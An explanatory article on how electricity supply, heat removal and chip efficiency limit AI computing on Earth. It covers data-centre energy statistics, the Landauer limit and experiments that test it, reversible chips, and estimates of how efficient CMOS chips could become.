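# Energy and heat limits on AI computing on Earth

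## How computing uses electricity and gives off heat

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems run on specialised computer chips. Most of these chips are in data centres, which house servers and the electrical and cooling equipment they need. The chips use electricity whenever they compute, and practically all of it turns into heat. The amount of AI computing possible on Earth therefore depends on how much power people can supply, how much heat they can remove and how much computing they get from each unit of energy.

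Computing's electricity use and heat had little practical importance while computing was a minor consumer of electricity, but its share has grown quickly. Data centres used 1.9 percent of US electricity in 2018 and 4.8 percent in 2025, according to *AI for AI* (2026), a paper on the power supply of AI data centres.

A joule is a unit of energy, about what it takes to lift an apple by a metre. Power is the rate at which energy flows, and a watt is one joule per second. A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts, a terawatt (TW) a trillion, and a petawatt (PW) a thousand terawatts. Electricity statistics mostly use the terawatt-hour (TWh), the energy that one terawatt delivers in an hour. A year has 8,760 hours, so dividing a yearly figure in TWh by 8.76 gives the average power in gigawatts.

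### One joule, from the power station to the open air

A coal plant turns between a third and a half of its fuel's energy into electricity, so it gives off one to two joules of heat for each joule of electricity it sends out. Wind and solar farms have no such exhaust heat. Resistance in the grid's lines and transformers then turns a few percent of the electricity into heat. If the loss is 7 percent, 0.93 joules of each joule sent out reach the data centre.

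Inside the building, some of the electricity runs fans, pumps and chillers, and some is lost in the equipment that steps the voltage down from the grid's thousands of volts to the volt or so at which chips work. Engineers measure this overhead by power usage effectiveness (PUE), the energy that enters the building divided by the energy that reaches the computing equipment. A PUE of 1.0 would mean no overhead. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that collects energy statistics, reports in *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) that PUE is 1.1 to 1.2 at the best sites of the largest cloud companies and 1.5 to 1.7 at older sites or those that firms run for themselves. About 0.78 of the original joule reaches the computing equipment at a PUE of 1.2, and about 0.58 at a PUE of 1.6.

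The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* reports that servers use about 60 percent of the electricity in modern data centres on average, storage about 5 percent and networking up to 5 percent. Cooling takes from 7 percent at efficient sites to over 30 percent at inefficient ones. Within an AI server, electricity goes to the accelerators (chips such as graphics processing units, or GPUs, which do very many calculations at once) and to ordinary processors, memory and the links between them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, estimates that a data centre full of one recent type of Nvidia server needs about 2.5 times the rated power of its AI chips. On that estimate, only about 0.37 of the original joule reaches the chips. The figure is rough because rated power is a maximum and the real draw varies with the work.

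Chips use electricity to move electric charge. Practically all present-day chips use CMOS, a transistor technology in which a small charge on a wire represents a 1 and its absence represents a 0. To write a 1, the circuit draws charge from the power supply, and about half of the energy turns to heat in the transistors and wires. The other half turns to heat when the circuit drains the charge to write a 0. Transistors also leak a little current when idle. Moving bits farther takes more energy because longer wires need more charge. IEA analysts find that memory access and traffic between chips account for a growing share of the energy AI systems use.

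By this point nearly all of the joule has become heat. The result of a calculation is stored as a pattern of charges or magnetic states that holds a negligible amount of energy, and the light that carries an answer to a user holds hardly more. Air or liquid then carries the heat from the chip to the outdoors. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts (MW, millions of watts) therefore gives off about 100 MW of heat. Large AI sites can draw more than that, while the IEA puts traditional data centres at 10 to 25 MW. The heat is also very concentrated. A single rack of AI servers, about the size of a large refrigerator, gives off as much heat as 30 gas boilers, according to an IEA comparison.

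### Power times efficiency

Computing has its own unit. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one basic step of arithmetic, such as the multiplication of two numbers, and the efficiency of a chip is the number of FLOP it performs for each joule. Since a watt is a joule per second, one identity connects the quantities:

computing rate (FLOP per second) = power (watts) × efficiency (FLOP per joule)

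Nvidia's H100, a GPU from 2022, for example, draws up to 700 watts and performs just under 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or about 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP per joule. Arithmetic on shorter numbers takes less energy, and many chips do roughly twice as many operations per joule when the number of bits halves, so a comparison between two chips means little unless both use the same format. The result also depends on whether one counts the electricity used by the chip alone or by the whole building. If the building draws 2.5 watts for each watt the chip draws, the H100 delivers only about 0.6 × 10¹² FLOP per joule taken from the grid.

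The identity follows from the definitions, but how far each of its two factors can rise is disputed. The IEA estimates that leading AI chips improved their performance per watt by roughly 30 to 40 percent a year over the past decade, though the gains are gradually slowing.

*Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (2026), a modelling study of the United States, treats electricity demand as the amount of computing people use multiplied by the energy each unit takes. A more efficient chip therefore lowers demand only if people do not use enough extra computing to cancel the saving. So far, the extra computing has more than cancelled it. The energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, according to the IEA, but the electricity use of AI-focused data centres still rose by 50 percent in 2025.

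A tenfold yearly fall is far more than chips alone could deliver. Much of it comes from software that reaches the same result with fewer operations, which a count of FLOP does not capture. Researchers therefore also use effective compute, the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency of the software. The IEA cites research in which the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance halved roughly every eight months. But people now also give AI much heavier work, which raises electricity use. The same IEA report gives about 0.05 watt-hours of GPU electricity for a short text from a medium-sized model and about 50 for an AI agent that reasons through a task in several steps. These figures are only indicative, but the gap is a thousandfold, so the agent would still use far more even if they were well off. A limit on FLOP per second is therefore a much looser limit on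 what AI can accomplish.

### The present scale

The IEA estimates that data centres of all kinds used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, or about 55 GW on average. Their use grew by 17 percent that year, while the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* puts growth in total electricity demand at 3 percent. The IEA's *Electricity Mid-Year Update 2026* (2026) puts world electricity consumption at 28,600 TWh, or about 3.3 TW on average.

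People use energy at a rate of about 20 TW, counting electricity, the oil in vehicles, the gas in boilers, the coal in steelworks and the fuel energy that power stations lose as heat. Far more energy reaches the top of the atmosphere as sunlight, about 170,000 TW. At the Earth's distance from the sun, sunlight delivers about 1,360 watts to each square metre that faces it, and the Earth intercepts it over a disc of about 1.28 × 10¹⁴ square metres.

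| Flow of energy | Average power | Compared with all data centres |
|---|---|---|
| All data centres, 2025 | 55 GW | 1 |
| World electricity use, 2025 | 3.3 TW | 60 times |
| World energy use in all forms | about 20 TW | 360 times |
| Sunlight at the top of the atmosphere | about 170,000 TW (170 PW) | 3 million times |

The top row is uncertain. Storrow (2026), in *Data centers' global power consumption jumps 17%*, reports a count by the International Data Center Authority, a think tank, that puts US data centres at 256 TWh in 2025, while *AI for AI* gives "more than 200". Such gaps come partly from differences in method. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use* explains that the data company S&P starts from installed capacity and has to assume how heavily operators use it, whereas the IEA estimates the consumption of computing equipment, cooling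 and infrastructure more directly.

Capacity and consumption are also easy to confuse. The research firm Gartner puts data-centre power demand in 2025 at 104 GW and consumption at 447 TWh, according to IANS's *Data center electricity demand to grow nearly 26 pc globally in 2026* (2026). That consumption works out to an average of only 51 GW over the year. The 104 GW is peak capacity, which operators fill gradually and seldom use in full, so a headline about 100 GW and another about 50 GW may describe the same buildings.

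Most statistical systems do not measure AI data centres separately, according to *AI Data Centers and Power System Sustainability* (2026), so analysts estimate AI's share of data-centre electricity from the hardware. That paper quotes an IEA estimate that servers with accelerators used about 15 percent of data-centre electricity in 2024. The most recent figures are Gartner's, from June 2026. AI-optimised servers used about 95 TWh in 2025 and will use 175 TWh in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI servers will consume more power than conventional data center hardware*, and IANS gives their share for 2026 as 31 percent. That share covers only the servers, and adding a fifth for cooling and conversion losses would bring it closer to 37 percent.

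The IEA instead counts all the electricity used by AI-focused data centres. It expects their use to more than triple to 465 TWh by 2030, which implies about 150 TWh in 2025. That is a little under a third of the total for all data centres, and an average of 17 GW. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, the AI chips whose sales it tracks would draw over 10 GW at full load, before any overhead. Applying the multiplier of 2.5 gives at least 25 GW of facility capacity. This is compatible with the IEA's figure, since average use could well be 17 GW if the chips run below their maximum for much of the year. AI's share in 2026 can fairly be put at about a third and is rising fast.

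Chatbots answering simple questions use very little of AI's electricity. The IEA calculated that 10 billion queries a day, about as many as all the world's internet searches, would use roughly 3.6 TWh a year, even at a high estimate of one watt-hour each. Training, video generation and agents presumably use most of the rest, but the companies have not published a breakdown.

### Four meanings of "ceiling"

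People who write about the limits of AI computing use "ceiling" to mean four different things, and much of their apparent disagreement comes from confusing these meanings.

Physical law sets some limits on computing that no invention can remove. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature releases at least about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat. This minimum is called the Landauer limit, and the only way to avoid it is reversible computing, which erases no information.

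Some limits on the energy efficiency of computing apply only to a particular technology. A CMOS transistor needs a swing of a few tenths of a volt to switch reliably between on and off, so each switching event uses a minimum amount of energy well above the Landauer limit, however engineers lay out the circuit. A different kind of switch would have a different minimum. Predictions that chips will stop improving usually refer to the CMOS limit, which applies only as long as the industry keeps using CMOS.

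Delays in getting power also limit how much computing can be running by a given date, though not how much could run eventually. According to the IEA, a data centre can be running in two to three years, but a grid connection can take five to ten in many places, and buyers of gas turbines wait around five years. By January 2026, companies had asked the Texas grid operator to connect over 230 GW of large new loads, mostly data centres, in a state whose demand has never exceeded 85 GW, though many of those projects will never be built.

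Finally, people choose some limits. Singapore paused new data centres in 2019 and has since invited applications for just 200 MW. Societies also choose how much warming to tolerate, although physics determines how much a given amount of heat warms the planet. In practice, people often choose a limit because construction cannot keep up with demand. Alberta's grid operator capped new data-centre connections at 1.2 GW because the grid could not grow in time to meet developers' requests for 16 GW, more than the Canadian province's peak demand.

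Estimates of how much AI computing the Earth could host differ by many factors of ten, largely because they are estimates of different limits. An estimate of what the industry can build and connect by 2030 would use a figure like the IEA's latest projection, which Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) gives as roughly 1,000 TWh a year, or 114 GW on average. An estimate based on the sunlight that reaches the Earth starts with about 1.5 million times as much power. Both can be right, but they differ even more if one uses the efficiency of today's chips and the other uses the best that thermodynamics allows. The amount of computing is power multiplied by efficiency, so errors and differences in the two multiply as well.

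The evidence is just as varied. Laboratory experiments can test a physical law but cannot show how soon a utility will deliver a transformer, and records of grid delays cannot show how much heat the planet can shed. It makes sense to take the kinds of evidence in turn, starting with the physics of a single bit, which applies to any computer that could be built.

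## The least energy a computation can take, in theory and in laboratory tests

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that a computer must give off heat whenever it loses information. His argument rests only on a single bit and the second law of thermodynamics, so it applies to every kind of computer.

### One bit in a box

One bit of memory can be modeled as a box with a single gas molecule inside and a removable wall across the middle. The bit is 0 when the molecule is in the left half and 1 when it is in the right half. The molecule is at the same temperature as the surrounding room, which stays constant. Erasing the bit means setting it to 0 whatever it was before, so the procedure must leave the molecule in the left half even if no one knows where it started.

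One procedure is to take out the wall, push a piston in from the right until it reaches the middle, put the wall back and withdraw the piston. Pushing takes work because the molecule keeps hitting the piston. In a volume V at absolute temperature T, a single molecule exerts an average pressure of kT/V, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Adding up pressure times change in volume while the volume shrinks from V to V/2 gives

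work = kT × ln 2

where ln 2, the natural logarithm of 2, is about 0.693. This holds if the piston moves slowly, and a fast piston needs more. The molecule ends up no hotter than it began, so all of the work has gone into the room as heat.

No procedure can erase a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 while releasing less than kT ln 2 of heat on average, because erasure lowers the memory's entropy. Entropy measures how many arrangements a system might be in, and for N equally likely arrangements it is k ln N. The bit therefore starts with an entropy of k ln 2 and ends with none, because it is then certainly 0. By the second law, total entropy does not fall on average, so the surroundings must gain at least the k ln 2 that the memory loses. Surroundings at temperature T gain Q/T when they absorb heat Q, so Q must be at least kT ln 2. *Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and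 Ciliberto, 2015) gives this derivation, which holds whatever material stores the bit.

At 300 kelvin, or 27°C, kT is 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules and the limit is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. One joule is therefore enough for at most about 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures. Converting this to FLOP per joule requires knowing how many bits each operation erases, which depends on the chip's design.

The limit is proportional to temperature, so a colder computer can erase bits with less energy. Cooling with liquid nitrogen lowers the limit by a factor of less than five, according to *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (Demaine, Lynch and colleagues, 2016). The refrigerator's energy use cancels this saving, because even an ideal refrigerator needs enough work to bring the heat released into a warm room back up to kT ln 2 per bit, where T is the room's temperature.

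Ordinary logic erases bits all the time. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. An output of 0 could have come from three different pairs of inputs, and the output doesn't show which. A NOT gate, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, loses no information, because the input can always be worked out from the output.

### Noise, speed and distance

*High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap* (Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer, 2014) reports that the lowest switching energies in computing were then about 1,000 kT, some 1,400 times the Landauer limit. Part of the gap comes from thermal noise, speed and distance, which Landauer's argument leaves out.

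Random thermal motion can flip a stored bit, so designers put an energy barrier between its two states. The chance that a random jolt carries the bit over a barrier of height E is about e^(−E/kT), so each extra kT makes an accidental flip 2.7 times rarer. Bérut and colleagues used lasers to hold a bead in water in one of two positions. The bead crossed a barrier of 2.2 kT about once every 10 seconds and a barrier of 8 kT about once every 3,000 seconds. A processor needs a much higher barrier. If 10¹¹ transistors each had a billion chances a second to fail, keeping errors below one a year would take a barrier of about 63 kT.

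The energy used to raise that barrier need not become heat, because a machine that raises and lowers the barrier gradually can in principle recover it. A CMOS gate cannot, because it drains its stored charge every time it switches, so reliability in present-day chips requires dissipating energy at each switch.

Allowing some errors lowers the minimum heat of erasing a bit. If an erasure succeeds with probability p, the minimum is kT × [ln 2 + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)]. At a success rate of 80 percent, this is 0.19 kT, compared with 0.69 kT for perfect erasure.

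Speed costs extra as well. For a bit that moves through a thick medium, such as a bead in water, the best possible erasure in a time τ takes

work = kT × (ln 2 + B/τ)

as Barros, Whitelam and colleagues (2026), in *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure*, explain. B is roughly the time the bit needs to drift at random from one state to the other. Erasing twice as fast doubles the excess over the limit. It also follows that a small, nimble bit can be both quick and cheap, since its B is short.

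For circuits, the best account of the trade-off between speed, error and heat comes from stochastic thermodynamics, the physics of heat and work in systems so small that random jolts matter. Helms, Chen and Limmer (2024), in *Stochastic thermodynamic bounds on logical circuit operation*, modelled CMOS circuits whose gates hold so few electrons that each hop counts. They started with a NOT gate. Its switching time varies at random, and a general theorem limits how regular it can be:

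(average time)² ÷ (variance of the time) ≤ heat ÷ 2kT

To keep its switching times within about 10 percent of the average, the gate has to give off at least 200 kT of heat. This timing requirement alone sets a minimum nearly 300 times the Landauer limit. The modelled gates gave off more than this minimum, which Helms and colleagues take as a sign that the gates are limited by their design rather than by thermodynamics. Lower voltages made the gate respond orders of magnitude faster but made its output much noisier.

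The same team modelled a memory cell, in which two NOT gates keep each other's output steady. They expressed its voltage in units of the thermal voltage, which is kT divided by the charge of an electron, or 26 millivolts at room temperature. At 2 thermal voltages a stored bit lasted about 100 nanoseconds before noise flipped it, and at 5 it lasted about 20 milliseconds. The energy to charge a wire grows with the square of the voltage, so the bit lasted 200,000 times as long for roughly six times the energy. In principle, then, reliability takes little extra energy once the voltage is well above the noise. Real chips run at about 0.7 volts, or 27 thermal voltages, partly because their transistors differ from one another, while the model treats them as identical.

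Landauer's argument sets no minimum energy for moving a bit over any distance, because moving a bit does not erase it. Conventional chips still use a lot of energy to move bits. A wire on a chip has a capacitance of roughly 0.2 femtofarads per micrometre, so charging one micrometre of it to 0.7 volts turns about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules into heat, some 17,000 times the Landauer limit.

### Computing without erasing

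In 1973 Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed how to make any computation reversible.

Reversible computers are built from gates whose inputs can be recovered from their outputs. The Toffoli gate, for example, takes three bits and flips the third only if the other two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two, which don't change. Applying the gate again returns the third bit to 0. With some spare bits, such gates can compute any logical function using only a constant factor more gates than ordinary logic.

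A long computation built this way leaves behind intermediate results, and erasing them at the end would take as much energy as erasing them along the way. Bennett's solution was to run the computation forward, copy the answer into blank memory and then run every step backward, which returns the workspace to its original blank state and leaves only the input and the answer. The unavoidable heat then depends on how many answers people eventually delete, not on how many steps the computation took.

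Avoiding erasure this way takes extra time and memory. Running the whole computation backward doubles the number of steps, and the record of intermediate results takes up memory until it is cleared. Demaine and colleagues note that general methods for making any program reversible can square the memory it needs or make its running time grow exponentially. A computer with fixed memory can't avoid erasing data indefinitely by storing more, because it will eventually run out of room.

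Specific problems can need much less extra time and memory to compute reversibly. Breadth-first search, a standard way of exploring a network, becomes reversible with no more than a constant-factor increase in both. The Floyd–Warshall algorithm finds the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network, but its reversible version needs about a thousand times the memory for a network of 1,000 points. Another method for the same problem, based on a form of matrix multiplication, can be made partly reversible, which keeps the memory small and still erases about a thousand times fewer bits. Partial reversibility may therefore be the better choice. AI models also rely on matrix multiplication, but they use floating-point arithmetic, and rounding each result discards bits.

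### The dispute over the proof

Most physicists accept Landauer's principle, but a small group of physicists and philosophers has long argued that nobody has proved it. John Norton, a philosopher of science at the University of Pittsburgh, is the most persistent of them.

One objection is that the derivation assumes a bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whereas a bit in a real memory has a definite value. *Critical Remarks on Landauer's principle of erasure-dissipation* (2014) argues that the even odds would be right only if someone waited until thermal noise had destroyed the information. The usual reply is that an erasing machine goes through the same motions whatever the bit's value, so the limit applies to the average energy it uses over many bits. For example, Bérut's team knew where their bead started each time, but their procedure did not use that knowledge.

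Defenders also appeal to Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that uses information about molecules to extract work from heat. If the demon knows which half of a box holds a single molecule, it can let the molecule push a piston outward and gain kT ln 2 of work. It must then clear its record before it can start again. If clearing the record took less energy than that, the demon could run an engine on the heat of the room alone, which would violate the second law. Andrew Jordan and Sreenath Manikandan argue this in *In response to "A Hot Mess"* (2019), a letter against Norton, and add that the principle agrees with the experiments. The argument assumes that the second law holds for single molecules, at least on average, so it won't persuade anyone who doubts that.

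Norton's more troubling objection is that Landauer's principle may be true but irrelevant. The thermodynamics of computation assumes that molecular-scale steps can give off as little heat as one likes. In *The End of the Thermodynamics of Computation*, Norton (2013) argues that random fluctuations rule this out. A process with no net push is as likely to drift backward as forward, so a computer has to use energy to make sure each step finishes. In *No-Go Result for the Thermodynamics of Computation*, Norton (2010) calculates that achieving 20 to 1 odds that a step has finished takes 3 kT, more than four times the Landauer limit, even if the step erases nothing.

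An influential 2007 proof by James Ladyman and colleagues did assume that some processes can run without dissipation. The philosopher Wayne Myrvold dropped that assumption in *Shakin' All Over* (2020) and derived Landauer's principle from statistical mechanics, including the fluctuations. He agrees with Norton that such a theorem would not matter if real processes always fell far short of the ideal. Norton published a further critique, *The Simply Uninformed Thermodynamics of Erasure*, in 2025.

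For computers that erase bits, Norton's argument about fluctuations would only raise the minimum energy, so a ceiling on computing based on Landauer's limit would still be too high. The argument matters more for reversible computing, where every step would dissipate a few kT. But one clock signal can drive a great many gates together, so the energy per gate would be small if the gates need no separate push. Whether they do depends as much on engineering as on physical principle.

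### Erasing single bits in the laboratory

Nobody could test the principle for half a century, because 10⁻²¹ joules is far too little heat to measure directly. Experimenters got around this by filming a tiny particle and calculating the heat from its path and the forces on it.

Bérut's team first tested the limit in 2012. They suspended a glass bead two micrometres across in water and switched a laser beam between two points about a micrometre apart, 10,000 times a second. The bead settled at one point or the other, which stood for 0 and 1. To erase the bit, they dimmed the laser to lower the barrier between the points, moved the water so that it dragged the bead towards 0, and then raised the barrier. They repeated this a few hundred times at each of several speeds. The average heat fell as the erasures took longer, and extrapolating the trend to an infinitely slow erasure gave 0.72 kT,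 against a predicted limit of 0.69 kT. Some individual erasures gave off less heat than the limit, and a few absorbed heat, but the averages approached it.

Dragging the bead took between 5 and 40 seconds, and the bead ended up in the right place at most about 95 percent of the time. The team averaged only the successful runs to approximate perfect erasure, and each average was uncertain by about 0.15 kT.

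Jun and colleagues removed some of these weaknesses in 2014. They tracked a fluorescent particle 200 nanometres across with a camera and pushed it with electric fields that a computer updated every 10 milliseconds. This "feedback trap" let them choose the barrier almost freely. They set it at 13 kT, and every erasure succeeded. As the cycles got slower, the average work approached 0.71 ± 0.03 kT. In a control, they lowered and raised the same barrier without tilting the particle to either side, so both states remained possible, and the work approached 0.05 ± 0.03 kT. This is strong evidence that the work is needed because information is lost, not because the particle is handled. Each cycle still took seconds or longer because the particle needed about 15 seconds to drift between its two positions.

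Other groups have since erased bits in electrical circuits, quantum systems and nanomagnets, which are tiny magnets like those that store data on hard disks. Barros's review reports that all of these erasures used energy on the order of kT. The most precise test so far comes from the same French laboratory. It uses a flexible micrometre-scale beam that vibrates about 1,000 times a second in air, and slow erasures lasting roughly a fifth of a second reach the limit to within 1 percent. Erasures of around a millisecond leave the beam no time to shed its heat, which raises the ideal energy for an erasure with a nearly frictionless beam from 0.69 kT to about 1 kT. For these fast erasures, Barros and colleagues used a neural network to search for better ways to move the barrier. At the highest speeds, the simple procedure failed almost completely, while the learned one failed in only 0.1 to 1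 percent of attempts.

Some experiments have erased a bit using less energy than kT ln 2 without violating Landauer's principle. In *Erasure without work in an asymmetric, double-well potential* (2016), the particle moved from a narrow well to a wider one, and the extra room offset part of the entropy that erasure removed. *Fooling the Landauer bound with a demon biased thermal bath* (2026) describes erasure at 78 percent of the room-temperature limit. A slight delay in the feedback loop cooled the memory below room temperature, which lowered the limit. Reversing the delay warmed the memory and raised the energy used to 120 percent.

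All these measurements count only the heat from the bit itself. The experimenters deliberately leave out the energy used by lasers, cameras, electrodes and computers, which was vastly larger. This exclusion is reasonable in a test of Landauer's principle, although *Critical Remarks* calls the tests flawed partly because of how they treat the control of the barrier. But a processor has to power its own controls, so even perfect agreement with kT ln 2 is no evidence that a processor could come near that limit.

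*Approaching Landauer's limit in a single superconducting vortex memory bit* (Fridman, Keren and colleagues, October 2026) reports the fastest of the new tests. The team stored a bit in the position of a vortex, a tiny whirlpool of current in a superconducting niobium film at 4.2 kelvin. An alternating current pushed the vortex back and forth between two resting places a few nanometres apart, and the team calculated the work from the lag between the push and the motion. Their equipment could only apply a steady oscillation, so they simulated a true erasure with a model that matched the data. The simulated erasure took about five times the energy of Landauer's limit at 150,000 cycles a second, and they expect about ten times at 250 million.

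The pairs of resting places that gave off the least heat made poor memories, however. In the pair behind the headline figure, the vortex hopped about 7,000 times a second when left alone, so it would lose its bit within a fraction of a millisecond. The pair that held a bit most securely also gave off the most heat. Refrigeration adds to the energy used, and Amir (2026), in *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'*, notes that it considerably shrinks a claimed million-fold advantage over today's chips. An ideal refrigerator needs about 70 joules of work to remove one joule at 4.2 kelvin, which brings the total to about five times the limit at room temperature. Real refrigerators need several times as much work.

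### Chips that recover their energy

Experiments on reversible operations have also supported the theory. The review *Landauer Bound in the Context of Minimal Physical Principles* reports that a reversible operation on a bit with an energy of 30 kT turned only 0.01 kT into heat. Doing the same in a working circuit requires changing how its wires charge.

A conventional chip charges a wire by applying the full voltage at once, which loses ½CV² as heat for a capacitance C and a voltage V. In adiabatic charging, the supply voltage instead rises gradually over a time t through a resistance R, and the heat is only about CV² × RC/t. Doubling the time halves the heat. The charge then flows back out just as gradually, and the power supply keeps most of the energy for the next cycle.

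When the chip runs at half speed, each operation takes half the energy, so the chip draws a quarter of the power. Hannah Earley, a co-founder of the London company Vaire Computing, told FirstPrinciples that two such chips would do the work of one at full speed while using half the power. AI suits this approach because many chips can share the work, but the customer has to buy twice as many. Slowing down stops saving energy at some point because longer operations lose more to leakage.

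Adiabatic circuits are larger than ordinary ones. *RENESIS* (2026), which presents a software tool that converts ordinary circuit designs into adiabatic ones, lists extra wires, leftover outputs and the steps needed to undo them. Erasing a bit in such a circuit takes a full CV² of energy rather than kT ln 2, because the charge has no path back to the supply. A reversible chip made of ordinary transistors would therefore lose much of its advantage if it erased even a modest share of its bits.

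The power supply is another difficulty because it usually needs an inductor, a coil that stores energy in a magnetic field, and inductors do not shrink as transistors do. *Scaling up Reversible Logic with HKI Superconducting Inductors* (2025) estimates that electricity use could fall by a factor of 10 to 1,000. It proposes placing a layer of superconducting inductors on top of the circuit. These inductors would work only at very low temperatures.

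Vaire's first test chip, Ice River, works at ordinary temperatures and contains both the reversible logic and the energy-recycling power supply. Michael Frank, a scientist at the company who built reversible test systems at MIT in the 1990s, told Science News that no earlier chip had combined the two. In August 2025 it used about 30 percent less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* reports energy-recovery factors of 1.77 for a simple array of capacitors and 1.41 for an adder, at 500 million cycles a second. A factor of 1.41 corresponds to a saving of 29 percent, consistent with the 30 percent figure. In May of that year, Kahn (2025) reported that the company estimated its technology could halve the electricity used for many computations.

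Ice River is a small demonstration containing only adders and shift registers, which pass bits along a line. Earley told eeNews Europe that the team had kept the logic simple and unoptimised so that it could concentrate on the power supply. A 30 percent saving would also leave switching energy far above the Landauer limit, since it would reduce 1,000 kT only to 700 kT. AMD's processors have used a related idea, recycling the energy of the chip's clock signal, since 2012, and Demaine's team puts the saving at 24 percent.

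Vaire designed its second chip to do more demanding logic and to compete with conventional circuits on speed, power and size. In April 2026, the analyst Peddie still described the company's chips as a proof of concept in *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips*. Vaire expects all computation to be reversible within 15 years. Aatmesh Shrivastava, a computer engineer at Northeastern University, called the Ice River result exciting but expects the technology to take a long time to become mainstream.

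## How efficient AI chips could become

Reversible chips are still small demonstrations, so for some years AI will keep running on ordinary CMOS chips, which turn stored electrical energy into heat every time they switch. How much further those chips can improve depends on the minimum energy one operation needs, which engineers can estimate by adding up the energy needed for each part of the operation.

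### Adding up the energy of one operation

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how efficient a chip could become if it were designed to save energy above all else. They considered operations on 4-bit numbers, because short numbers take less energy to process and AI tolerates them better than most software does. Such a chip uses energy mainly by switching transistors, charging the wires between them, and leaking current.

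The switching energy per operation is the energy per switch multiplied by the number of switches. A switch working at the Landauer limit would make far too many errors, and earlier analyses put the minimum energy for a reliable switch between 3 × 10⁻²⁰ and 6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. Ho's team raised the upper end to 10⁻¹⁸ joules. To count the switches, they started from a circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers with about 300 transistors. Typically only a tenth of a chip's transistors switch in each clock cycle, so they set the minimum at 30 switches per operation. They set the maximum at 3,000 because real chips contain much more than multipliers. Nvidia's H100 has about 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation it performs per clock cycle. Even if only a third of them serve that arithmetic, that is ten times as many as a bare multiplier should need.

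For the wires, the formula is

energy = capacitance per metre × wire length per switch × number of wires × voltage²

The capacitance per metre of chip wire hardly changed between 2007 and 2022, so Ho's team assumed it could improve at most tenfold. They estimated that the wire length per switch, roughly 240 nanometres today, could fall to 190 in the worst case and 12.5 in the best, which would require transistors only a few nanometres across. They assumed one wire for each switch and a voltage of 0.1 to 0.6 volts, compared with about 0.7 today. The theoretical minimum is 0.036 volts, but a transistor would then pass only about four times as much current when on as when off, and correcting the resulting errors would probably cancel the energy savings.

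Ho's team left out leakage because modern fin-shaped transistors leak very little. A chip with 80 billion of them would lose about a hundredth of a watt. With the leakage typical of older, flat transistors, the same chip would lose 520 watts, about three-quarters of the H100's rated power. Leaving leakage out is safe only while voltages stay fairly high. Some of the circuit studies they cite found that energy use is lowest near 0.2 volts because leakage dominates below that, so 0.1 volts is an optimistic choice.

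The energy of an operation is then the sum of the switching and wire energies. Because the inputs are uncertain, the team repeatedly drew random values from each range, treating every factor of ten as equally likely and allowing for an unknown degree of correlation between the inputs. The geometric mean of the results was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule for 4-bit numbers. The standard deviation was 0.7 orders of magnitude, so the true limit could easily be five times higher or lower. At the midpoints of the ranges, switching and wires each use about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules, so eliminating the wire energy would only about double the limit.

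A 16-bit multiplier needs roughly 16 times as many gates as a 4-bit one, which lowers the limit to 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per joule for 16-bit numbers. The H100 reaches 1.4 × 10¹², which left room for a 207-fold improvement. Ho's team estimated a 50 percent chance that gains would end by that point.

This estimate is an upper limit only for CMOS chips broadly similar to today's. Ho's team excluded reversible logic, analog circuits, chips that represent data with light or electron spin, and engineered nanomaterials such as carbon nanotubes. They also excluded computing in memory, which means doing arithmetic where the data are stored. Any of these might exceed the limit.

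For ordinary chips, though, the estimate is optimistic because it covers only the short wires inside the arithmetic units. Fetching one bit from a separate memory chip takes about 5 picojoules (5 × 10⁻¹² joules), so fetching a 4-bit number takes about 20. This is about 100,000 times the energy of an operation at the CMOS limit, so a chip would have to use each number about 100,000 times before computing took as much energy as fetching. Unless moving data also takes much less energy, real workloads will fall well short of the estimated efficiency, as they already do. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that data movement dominates the energy of AI computing and that a chip's peak efficiency does not predict how much energy a real workload will use.

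### From erased bits to operations

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough note from a research group that studies advanced AI, starts from the Landauer limit, which allows about 3 × 10²⁰ bit erasures per joule at room temperature. An operation on two 8-bit numbers produces one 8-bit number, so it erases 8 bits. Forethought adds a little for intermediate results and rounds to 10 erasures per operation, which gives a limit of 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule. That is about 3 million times (6.5 orders of magnitude) the note's estimate for chips at the time, about 10¹³ FLOP per joule.

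For 8-bit numbers, the two limits differ by a factor of about 25,000, or 4.4 orders of magnitude. The limits given above differ by a factor of only 6,400 because the CMOS limit is for 4-bit numbers. An 8-bit multiplier needs about four times as many gates as a 4-bit one, so the CMOS limit for 8-bit numbers is about 1.2 × 10¹⁵.

Part of the gap between the CMOS and Forethought estimates comes from the energy per event. At the midpoint of Ho's range, a switch uses 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, about 60 times the Landauer limit, because a CMOS gate discards the whole charge that makes its bit reliable. A larger part comes from the number of events. The midpoint of the CMOS estimate implies about 1,200 switches for an 8-bit operation, 120 times Forethought's 10 erasures. Together, these differences account for a factor of 7,200. The remaining factor of about 3.5 comes from the wires and from averaging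 over wide ranges.

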